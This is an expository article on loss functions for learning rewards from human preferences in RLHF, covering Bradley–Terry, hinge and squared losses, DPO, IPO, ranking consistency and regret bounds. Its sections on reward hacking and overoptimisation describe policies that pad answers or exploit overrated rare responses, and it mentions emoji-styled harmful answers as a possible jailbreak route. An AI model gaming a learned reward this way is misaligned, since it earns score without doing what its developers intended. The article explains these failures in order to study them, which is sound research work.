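# Loss functions for learning rewards from human preferences, and what they mean for the risks of advanced AI

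## How human comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their output. People pick the better of two responses to the same request. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives any response a single number as its score. They then train the original system to produce responses that score highly. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone.

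Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the preference loss, a measure of the model's mismatch with the human choices. Several losses will train a network to score preferred responses above rejected ones, but they space the scores differently, which affects how the final system behaves. The standard choice is the log loss, which follows from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, noted that earlier work on loss functions for reward learning was very limited, and argued that the log loss makes the learned reward less flexible than the system's later training requires.

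### The stages of training

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the pattern for most later projects. The researchers began with a language model already trained to predict text. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting policy, where "policy" means the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

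Imitation is limited as a training method because good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like politeness or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. It gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The dataset entry consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, so it doesn't show whether the annotator chose the second answer for its accuracy, its length or its caution.

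The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking gathers comparisons quickly, since a ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the pairs within one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

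To build the reward model, the researchers took the starting policy and replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which the new layer multiplies the network's internal state at the end of the response by a list of weights to give the score.

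In the last stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. This stage needs no new human labels. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them.

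### From choices to a loss

Annotators supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, so fitting one to the other needs an assumption about how the two are related. Bradley and Terry assumed that every item has a positive strength, and that an item wins a comparison with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward r, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

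P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that contains only the reward gap, Δ = r(A) − r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. Solving the formula for the gap shows that it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. This gives rewards a unit, since a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whatever the responses are about.

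Economists derive the same formula from a random utility model. In this model, each response has a fixed reward, the annotator's impression of it adds random noise, and the annotator picks whichever response seems better at that moment. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model is the case in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. When two responses have similar rewards, the noise often reverses the annotator's choice.

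The loss now follows by maximum likelihood, the statistical rule of choosing the parameters under which the observed data were most probable. Suppose there are N comparisons, and let Δᵢ be the gap in comparison i, always taken as the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. If the choices are independent, the probability of observing all of them is the product σ(Δ₁) × σ(Δ₂) × … × σ(Δ_N). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Changing the sign turns a maximum into a minimum, and dividing by N gives an average:

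log loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all comparisons of log σ(Δᵢ).

The loss for a single comparison is −log σ(Δ), which some papers write as log(1 + exp(−Δ)). The table shows the loss at several gaps Δ. A negative gap means the reward model ranked the pair in the wrong order.

| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the observed choice, σ(Δ) | Log loss | Strength of the push, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
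| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The contractors' 73% agreement gives a rough idea of where real data fall in this table. If every pair had the same gap and two annotators chose independently according to the Bradley–Terry model, 73% agreement would mean that each preferred the better response with a probability of about 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Real gaps vary a great deal from pair to pair, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

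### Why the gradient fades

The last column of the table comes from the gradient, which fixes the direction and size of each change to the network during training. For one comparison,

gradient of the loss = (σ(Δ) − 1) × gradient of Δ.

The first factor sets the strength of the update, and the second is the direction in parameter space that widens the gap. The size of the first factor, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the reward model gives to the choice the annotator did not make, so it measures the model's error on that pair. When the gap is large and in the right direction, there is almost no error left to correct. At a gap of 3, the first factor is about a tenth of its size at a gap of 0. The loss is therefore nearly flat at large gaps, which is one of the features that Hong and colleagues set out to change.

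A label's push on the gap Δ never quite reaches zero, so if every label on a pair agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. When labels disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer A to B. Their labels push the gap up, the other 27 push it down, and the average slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − 0.73. The two sides balance when the predicted probability is 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising the log loss moves the reward model's predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human data. Often only one person labels a given pair, and opposing labels on similar pairs then balance through the reward model's shared parameters.

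How much a reward model learns from each comparison depends on the network as well as the loss formula, because of the second factor in the gradient. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) showed that the size of this factor depends on how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are. Among pairs on which the reward model was equally wrong, those with more distant representations produced larger updates. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have very different representations, so that pair produces a strong update. A correct program and a near-copy with one logical error have almost the same representation, so the update is weak even if the model has ranked them wrongly. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the weakest updates.

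### Only gaps are learned

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of those rewards, so the predicted probabilities, the loss and the gradient stay the same. This holds even if a different amount is added for each prompt. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, however many are collected. If a poem scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 2, the scores give no evidence about which response is better.

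Losing this information does no harm in the standard setup. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they imply the same human preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective. Developers can therefore choose a convenient level for the scores. OpenAI's researchers, for example, shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

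### What the policy does with the gaps

A policy that only maximised the learned reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that response was unlike anything the annotators had compared. The reward model is unreliable on such responses. For example, if the preferred responses in the data tended to be longer, the reward model may have learned to reward length, and the policy can raise its reward by padding its answers. Reward hacking is behaviour like this that earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher learned reward still means a better result.

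The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost on the policy for moving away from its starting point. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting policy gives to response y on prompt x, and π(y | x) for the probability under the new policy. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

(average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that the new policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for diverging from π₀.

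This problem has an exact solution:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π₁, multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective reduces it to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ is the best policy. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. PPO approaches π₁ by sampling responses, and may not reach it.

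For any two responses, Z(x) cancels, and the odds between them are the starting odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). If both responses start out equally likely and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives odds of exp(2), about 7 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives exp(4), about 55 to 1. The starting policy still matters. If the better response began ten times less likely than the other, a gap of 1 would leave it slightly less likely even after training.

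The annotators' odds in the same comparison were exp(Δ). If the two responses start with equal probability and β = 1, the policy chooses between them in the same proportions as the annotators did. At β = 0.5, the policy's odds are the square of the annotators' odds, so a response that 73% of people preferred gets 88% of the pair's combined probability, and one that 88% preferred gets 98%. How a loss spaces its rewards matters mainly because small differences in the gaps between rewards become large differences in behaviour.

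Some differences in the spacing of rewards don't affect the policy. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because the rewards enter the solution only through r/β. Suppose one loss gives three responses rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 2 and 4. A developer who doubles β for the second reward model gets the same policy. Since developers tune β anyway, a new loss that only stretches all the gaps by the same factor has no advantage over changing β.

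Now suppose a third loss gives rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The order is the same, but no value of β will turn these gaps into the earlier ones. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.5, the top response gets 87% of the probability under the first set of rewards and 99.7% under the third. Lamparth and colleagues conclude more generally that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair of responses and still produce different policies. The choice of preference loss matters when it changes the gaps unevenly or changes the order of the responses. The gaps can also change unevenly across prompts. A single β normally applies to all prompts, so a loss that doubled the gaps on programming questions but not medical ones would move the policy further from its starting point on programming questions.

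### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the preference loss to the policy itself. It uses the expression for the reward derived above, β log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Z(x) term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards, leaving only terms in π₁ and π₀. A developer can then minimise the log loss of that difference directly on the comparison data, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the log loss, so a developer who uses it still has to decide whether that loss is the right one.

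## What the argument claims and what a principled loss should guarantee

Hong and colleagues link the choice of preference loss to the risks of advanced AI. Their argument consists of four claims:

- Before models like ChatGPT became popular, researchers had done little work on loss functions for reward learning.
- The preference loss affects which reward the model learns.
- The learned reward affects how well the trained policy performs.
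- Better-founded losses may help people control the risks of advanced AI systems.

Hong and colleagues tested the links from loss to reward and from reward to policy, using simulated robots and a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how well the robots performed their tasks and how often an AI judge preferred the language model's summaries and replies. They did not test the claim about risk, which is a single sentence at the end of their paper.

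They hope for "more principled" methods but don't define the term. A natural reading is that a principled loss comes with a provable guarantee that minimising it gives the developer something worth having. Researchers were proving and disproving such guarantees for ranking losses long before RLHF, which is relevant to the claim that the topic is neglected.

### Was the subject neglected?

Hong and colleagues name three earlier losses, all of which appeared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Song and colleagues (2023) used one kind of loss for open-ended questions, where people can reasonably disagree, and another for questions that need a clear-cut answer. Hong and colleagues object that someone must first sort the questions, and that some are a mix of both. IPO, by Azar and colleagues, changes DPO's loss to limit overfitting.

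The remaining one is a hinge loss. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it directly to the policy π. For one comparison it is

max(0, δ − (log π(preferred response) − log π(rejected response))),

where δ is the margin. They set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing once the policy makes the preferred response about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. A separate term keeps the policy near its starting point. Human raters preferred the summaries of their 770-million-parameter policy to those of a 6-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons, though the two did about equally well at matched lengths. Hong and colleagues' objection is that the gradient vanishes beyond the margin, which limits how large a reward gap the loss can teach.

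The hinge loss had already been used to learn from preferences. Around 2000, researchers working on search engines began to train scoring functions on pairs of results, one of which a user had preferred. Ranking support vector machines applied the hinge loss to the difference between the two scores, and RankBoost used an exponential loss. RankNet used the cross-entropy of a logistic function of the score difference, which is the same log loss that RLHF uses.

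These researchers also asked what such losses achieve. They wanted few pairs in the wrong order, but that count changes in jumps as the scores move, so gradient methods cannot reduce it directly. Ranking algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute. The substitute is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the number of misordered pairs to its minimum. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that the common convex pairwise losses are inconsistent, even when the majority preferences form a clear order without cycles. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima to trap the training.)

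An example with proportions from one of their proofs shows how the log loss can fail. Suppose people make 100 comparisons among three responses. They prefer A to B all 25 times they compare the two. They prefer A to C 50 times and C to A 24 times. They compare B and C once and prefer B. The order A, B, C contradicts 24 of these choices, which is the fewest possible. But the log loss is lowest when C scores 0.8 below A and B scores 3.3 below A, which gives the order A, C, B and contradicts 25. B scores so low because it lost every comparison with A, and its single win over C has too little effect on the loss to offset that. Collecting more data in the same proportions would give the same order.

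Duchi and colleagues showed that adding a margin that grows with the strength of the preference does not fix the problem. They proposed a linear loss with a penalty on extreme scores, which in effect sorts the items by their balance of wins minus losses. In the example, the balances are +51 for A, −24 for B and −27 for C, so this loss gives the right order. The loss is consistent only when the balances agree with the majority preferences. In a later journal paper, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan attributed much of the failure of existing methods to unrealistic assumptions about the available data, and proposed combining people's preferences before fitting the scores.

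In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari went further in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* and proved that no convex loss of any form is consistent for the number of misordered pairs. Their counterexample also needs only three items. Suppose 80 of 100 people say only that C beats A, and the other 20 rank A first, B second and C third. The orders BCA and CAB tie for the fewest contradictions, with 40 each. If a convex loss were consistent, some scores for each order would be nearly optimal, and by convexity so would every blend of the two sets of scores. The two orders disagree about A and B but both put C above A, so some blend ties A and B below C. Breaking that tie either way would then have to give one of the best orders, but one way gives CBA, which has 60 contradictions.

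The choices in both examples are impossible under the Bradley–Terry model. In the 100 comparisons, A always beats B and B always beats C, yet C beats A about a third of the time, and no single reward per response can produce that pattern. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the reward model is flexible enough, the log loss is lowest at the true reward gaps, so minimizing it with enough data also gives the right order. The older results therefore show what can go wrong when the model is misspecified. They also depend on the measure of error. Calauzènes and colleagues note that consistent convex losses exist for discounted cumulative gain, a common score for search results that gives more weight to the top of the list.

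So the general subject had been studied, but most of the theory had not been carried over to RLHF. Ranking theorists judged a loss by the order it produced, because a search engine only sorts its results. They had little reason to study the size of each reward gap, which also affects the policy in RLHF. Hong and colleagues' complaint is therefore much stronger about the spacing of rewards than about their order.

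By 2026 the complaint was out of date. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) extended the theory of consistency to language models and proved that, for neural networks, the standard losses do not guarantee the right order without a margin. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for data in which some labels are reversed. The hinge loss has become a routine option, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select a version of it with one line of configuration in TRL, a library for training language models. Much of this newer work applies the loss to the policy itself, as DPO does.

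### Three possible guarantees

A loss might guarantee, for example, that the reward model predicts the right choice probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means learning the right differences in reward between the options.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, examined when the log loss achieves this. They contrasted reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 chatbots had over 26,000 matches each on average, enough to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each response only once, so the reward model has to score it partly from comparisons of responses with similar features. Sun and colleagues proved that a suitable network fitted with the log loss recovers the true reward gaps as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward varies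 smoothly with those features and few comparisons are nearly certain.

Their bound on the error in the estimated reward gap between two responses contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that people prefer the first response. The factor is 4 when p is 0.5, about 21 when p is 0.95 and about 101 when p is 0.99. When people nearly always prefer one response, their choices show clearly which is better but give little information about how much better.

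A less demanding guarantee is that the rewards put responses in the right order, with better responses always receiving higher rewards, but gaps of any size between them. The developer really wants low regret, which means the trained policy earns nearly as much true reward as the best available policy.

If a reward model has exactly the right choice probabilities for every pair of responses, it also ranks the responses correctly. If the ranking is exactly right, a policy that always gives the top-scoring response has no regret. With a KL penalty, a correct ranking no longer guarantees this, because the policy also depends on the gaps between scores. Training on a sample can at best make the reward model right on average, and then either implication can fail.

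### The case that order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order. Its job is to identify good responses, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the same ones. They call this property order consistency and write it, for any two responses A and B with true reward r and learned reward r̂, as

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

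Nobody observes the true reward, so linking the order in the labels to the true order requires an assumption. The argument assumes that annotators choose the better response with a probability that rises from one half towards certainty as the true reward gap grows. The Bradley–Terry model is one case of this, with a logistic curve, but the assumption also allows other curves.

They then prove a bound under two assumptions. First, the reward model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Second, on all but a share κ of the pairs, the annotators choose the better response with a probability of at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Under these assumptions, the learned order matches the true one on at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs.

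Real preference data are far from meeting these conditions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the reward model must match 99% of the labels and the annotators must be right at least 97% of the time, and even then the bound guarantees the right order on only 60% of pairs, minus κ. If the model matches fewer than about 94% of the labels, no choice of ε and δ makes the bound greater than zero. Zhao and colleagues' reward model matched 71% of human labels, and their pairwise ranking model matched 73%. Even a perfect reward model might fail the conditions. If a typical annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, as the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate roughly suggests, a model with the true order would match only 84% of the labels. The theorem gives a reason to aim for agreement with the labels, but in practice the evidence that a reward model orders responses correctly has to come from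 experiments.

If only the order of responses matters, developers can drop the structure of the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues instead split each comparison into two examples, one response marked as a winner and the other as a loser. They train a classifier to predict the mark from the prompt and the response, and use its log-odds as the reward. This works with any standard classifier, including decision-tree methods that cannot easily use the paired loss. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward estimates how often a response wins against the responses it might have been compared with, so it depends partly on how strong those responses were.

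Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for the human annotators, so the researchers could vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. To test a reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and checked its score under the stand-in annotator. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Error rates above 10%, where the classifiers did better, are more realistic for human annotators who disagree as often as the InstructGPT contractors did.

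In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts worked better than the standard setup, which compares only responses to the same prompt. Two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make more mistakes. In Sun and colleagues' model with normally distributed rewards, doubling the spread of the rewards raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%, and mixing prompts is one way to widen the spread. A developer who wants the right order should therefore collect easy comparisons. This conflicts with their result on reward gaps, which implies that a developer who needs accurate gaps should include many comparisons between responses of similar quality.

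Their test was also limited because keeping the best of 500 responses uses only the order of the scores, so every reward model with the same order would get the same result. The test therefore gives no evidence about training with a KL penalty, where the gaps between scores matter too. Sun and colleagues make a good case that order is enough when the reward model only selects among finished responses, but that case does not extend to the usual RLHF objective.

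Other experiments show that a reward model can order pairs well and still produce a poor policy. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with the log loss on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The model that best predicted preferences was right on 93.2% of pairs, and its policy earned a true return of 745. The best policy earned 1,325, from a model that was right on 92.1%. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers picked the second policy for its return, but choosing by accuracy gave a return 44% lower. On the two other robot tasks, the return was 4% and 6% lower.

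The mismatch can be more extreme when the loss trains the policy directly. *ECHO* (2026) describes training a language model on ranked lists of four responses, with a loss that extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to lists. On 600 new lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. Yet almost every text it generated degenerated into repeating the string "textt". The same training made 14 of 17 language models collapse. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the listed responses, so it does not directly control how much probability goes to everything else. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder case in 2023, when they applied their hinge loss directly to human comparisons. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer.

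### Low error with high regret

A nearly perfect reward model can produce the worst possible policy. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses with true rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, but gives a score of 2 to a response whose true reward is 0. Its average error is 2/1,000, or 0.002, and it orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the response with the wrong score. If the best response has a true reward of 1, the policy earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

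The damage depends on how strongly the policy is optimized for the score. A system that generates 10 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will output the worthless response about 1% of the time. With 500 responses, as in Sun and colleagues' test, it will do so 39% of the time. Under a KL penalty, if the correct scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worthless response gets 1.7% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 99.5% at β = 0.1.

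In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas (2025) summarised general results on this problem, obtained with Leon Lang and four other colleagues. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. To apply this definition, the developer must fix how much error to allow in the reward model and how much regret to allow in the policy.

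One of their theorems shows that if the training data give every possible response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the rarer the least likely response is, the smaller the error must be. In the example above, a worthless response can overtake the best one only if the errors add up to at least 1, so an average error below 0.001 would rule that out. With a million equally likely responses, the average error would have to be below one in a million. A language model can produce vastly more texts than that, and most of them are extremely unlikely.

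If the developer fixes the allowed error in advance, many realistic distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses responses that the training data rarely include, because a reward model can overrate those responses while barely raising its average error. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary English, all with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could score the emoji answers highly and still fit the data well. Collecting more data may not solve the problem, because there are many such styles. If 1,000 harmful policies use non-overlapping sets of responses, at least one of those sets makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, however the developer distributes it.

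Lukas and colleagues proved a version for RLHF itself, with Bradley–Terry preferences and a KL penalty. It applies when, for every prompt, there is some bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. The KL penalty makes such a response harder to reach but does not rule it out. Suppose the starting policy gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, all the other responses have equal rewards, and β is 0.5. The harmful response then needs a learned reward about 9.2 higher than the rest to take 99% of the probability after training. This is a large error, but if annotators compare responses drawn from the starting policy, the harmful one appears in only about two comparisons in a million. Each of those adds about 9.2 to the total log loss, so the error raises the average by only about 0.00002. As the harmful response gets rarer, the reward it needs grows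 only logarithmically, while the number of comparisons that could expose the error falls in proportion to the response's probability.

The broader results do not depend on the log loss. Lukas and colleagues showed that many common training objectives are bounded by the same kind of average error, so their negative results carry over to those objectives. A better preference loss can improve what a reward model learns from the comparisons it has, but it cannot supply evidence about responses that the comparisons leave out. Low regret also depends on which responses the annotators see and on how far the policy moves from them. For training without a penalty, Lukas and colleagues found a set of linear inequalities that exactly tests whether a data distribution is safe. Computing these inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so the test is useful only in small artificial problems.

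These are all worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single possible reward model fits the data and leads to a bad policy, even when ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Neural networks often generalise better than worst-case theory suggests, and a reward model that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in several languages may well penalise them when they are written in cat emojis. Lukas describes the results as weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The results could explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out answers a model should refuse, but how many real failures arise this way is unknown.

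## How the shape of the loss sets the gaps between rewards

A preference loss determines how far apart the reward model places the responses that people compared, but it gives no information about other responses. The losses in this section are all functions of the reward gap Δ. They differ in how their slope changes as the gap grows, and so in how strongly each label affects the gap.

### Where each loss stops pushing

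The table shows the push at four gaps, with any margin or target set to 1. A positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it. Changing the learning rate scales a whole row up or down, so the pattern along each row matters more than the overall size of the numbers.

| Loss | Formula | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
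| Hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − Δ)² | 6 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ)² | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic hinge | max(0, 1 − Δ)³ | 27 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The log loss always pushes the gap wider, but the push weakens quickly as the gap grows. If gradient descent acted directly on a single gap, getting from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as long as getting from 0 to 5. The hinge loss pushes with full force up to the margin and not at all beyond it, so it has no effect on a gap of 2 or a gap of 5. The squared loss pulls the gap toward a target value. At a gap of 2 it pulls the two rewards back together, and at a gap of 5 it pulls four times as hard, even though the reward model has ranked the pair correctly. The squared and cubic hinge losses, which belong to the polynomial hinge family, never pull the rewards back together.

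The losses also treat misranked pairs differently. The log loss's gradient with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in size, so a badly misranked pair counts for little more than a mildly misranked one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, argue for the squared hinge when training classifiers to score positive examples above negative ones. If every pair in a batch falls short of the margin, the plain hinge weights them all equally, so the update doesn't depend on which pairs are worst. The squared hinge pushes harder on the worst pairs and ignores those that already meet the margin. Experiments on 16 image and text tasks supported their account. But the labels in that setting are known classes, whereas human annotators often disagree, so a loss that pushes hard on misranked pairs may fit the reward model to mistaken labels.

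The log loss resembles the hinge loss with its corner rounded off. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this resemblance to explain a weakness of DPO. Because DPO measures the gap relative to the starting policy, its loss can be low even when the trained policy still favors the rejected response. Suppose the starting policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 10 times. With β = 1, the gap is 2.3 and the loss is only 0.095, although the rejected response is still 10 times as likely as the preferred one.

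Switching between a log loss and a hinge loss can make little difference in practice. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) replaced DPO's log loss with a hinge. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, by 0.2 percentage points, or by 1.35 points after correcting for answer length.

### How disagreement becomes a gap

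When people disagree about a pair, the gap settles where the opposing pushes cancel. If a share p of people prefer A to B, this happens where p × push(Δ) = (1 − p) × push(−Δ). Solving the equation for each loss gives these gaps for a pair considered on its own:

| Loss | 73% prefer A | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no limit |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | any gap from 1 up |
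| Squared | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.98 | any gap from 1 up |
| Cubic hinge | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.82 | any gap from 1 up |

The log loss sets the gap between two responses' rewards to the log-odds of the preference, and the squared loss sets it to 2p − 1, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. The hinge loss sets the gap to the full margin whenever a majority prefers one response, so a response that 51% of people prefer ends up as far ahead as one that 99% prefer. A developer who uses the hinge loss learns the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference.

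Retuning β does not remove these differences. Suppose 73% of raters prefer one response in a first pair, 99% prefer one in a second pair, and the responses within each pair start out equally likely. With the log loss and β = 0.5, the trained policy favors the majority's choice by about 7 to 1 in the first pair and 9,801 to 1 in the second. If the developer switches to the squared loss and lowers β until the odds for the first pair are again 7 to 1, the odds for the second are only about 69 to 1.

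In a real dataset, the gaps also have to be consistent with one another, because each response has only one reward. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 98.8% prefer A to C, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. Minimizing the log loss fits all three pairs exactly, with gaps of 2.2, 2.2 and 4.4. For the squared loss, the best gaps for each pair separately are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.98, but the first two must add up to the third. With equal numbers of comparisons, the total squared loss is lowest at 0.59, 0.59 and 1.18. The first two gaps are smaller than their separate best values because widening them would push the gap between A and C even further above its own.

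### When one response always wins

If everyone prefers response A to response B, the log loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this can cancel the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near its starting point. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap and β is the strength of the penalty. When Δ is infinite, the best policy never produces B, however large β is.

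People rarely all prefer the same option in a pair, but a small sample of their choices is often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When the labels are unanimous, a network that could fit every pair separately would learn an infinite gap between the two rewards, even though an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of only 1.4.

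Azar and colleagues observe that a separate reward model offers some protection because in practice it underfits. Its rewards stay finite, even though infinite rewards would minimise the loss, and developers often add regularisation to keep them moderate. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model in the next stage. DPO skips the reward model, so it lacks this protection. Stopping training early helps, but the developer then relies on the stopping time, rather than β, to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

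Their own remedy, IPO, starts from a different objective. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF in effect trains the policy to raise the log-odds that people prefer its responses. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, and keeps the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues showed that a developer can do this by minimising a squared loss on each comparison:

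(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log(π(A)/π(B)) − log(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) and A is the preferred response.

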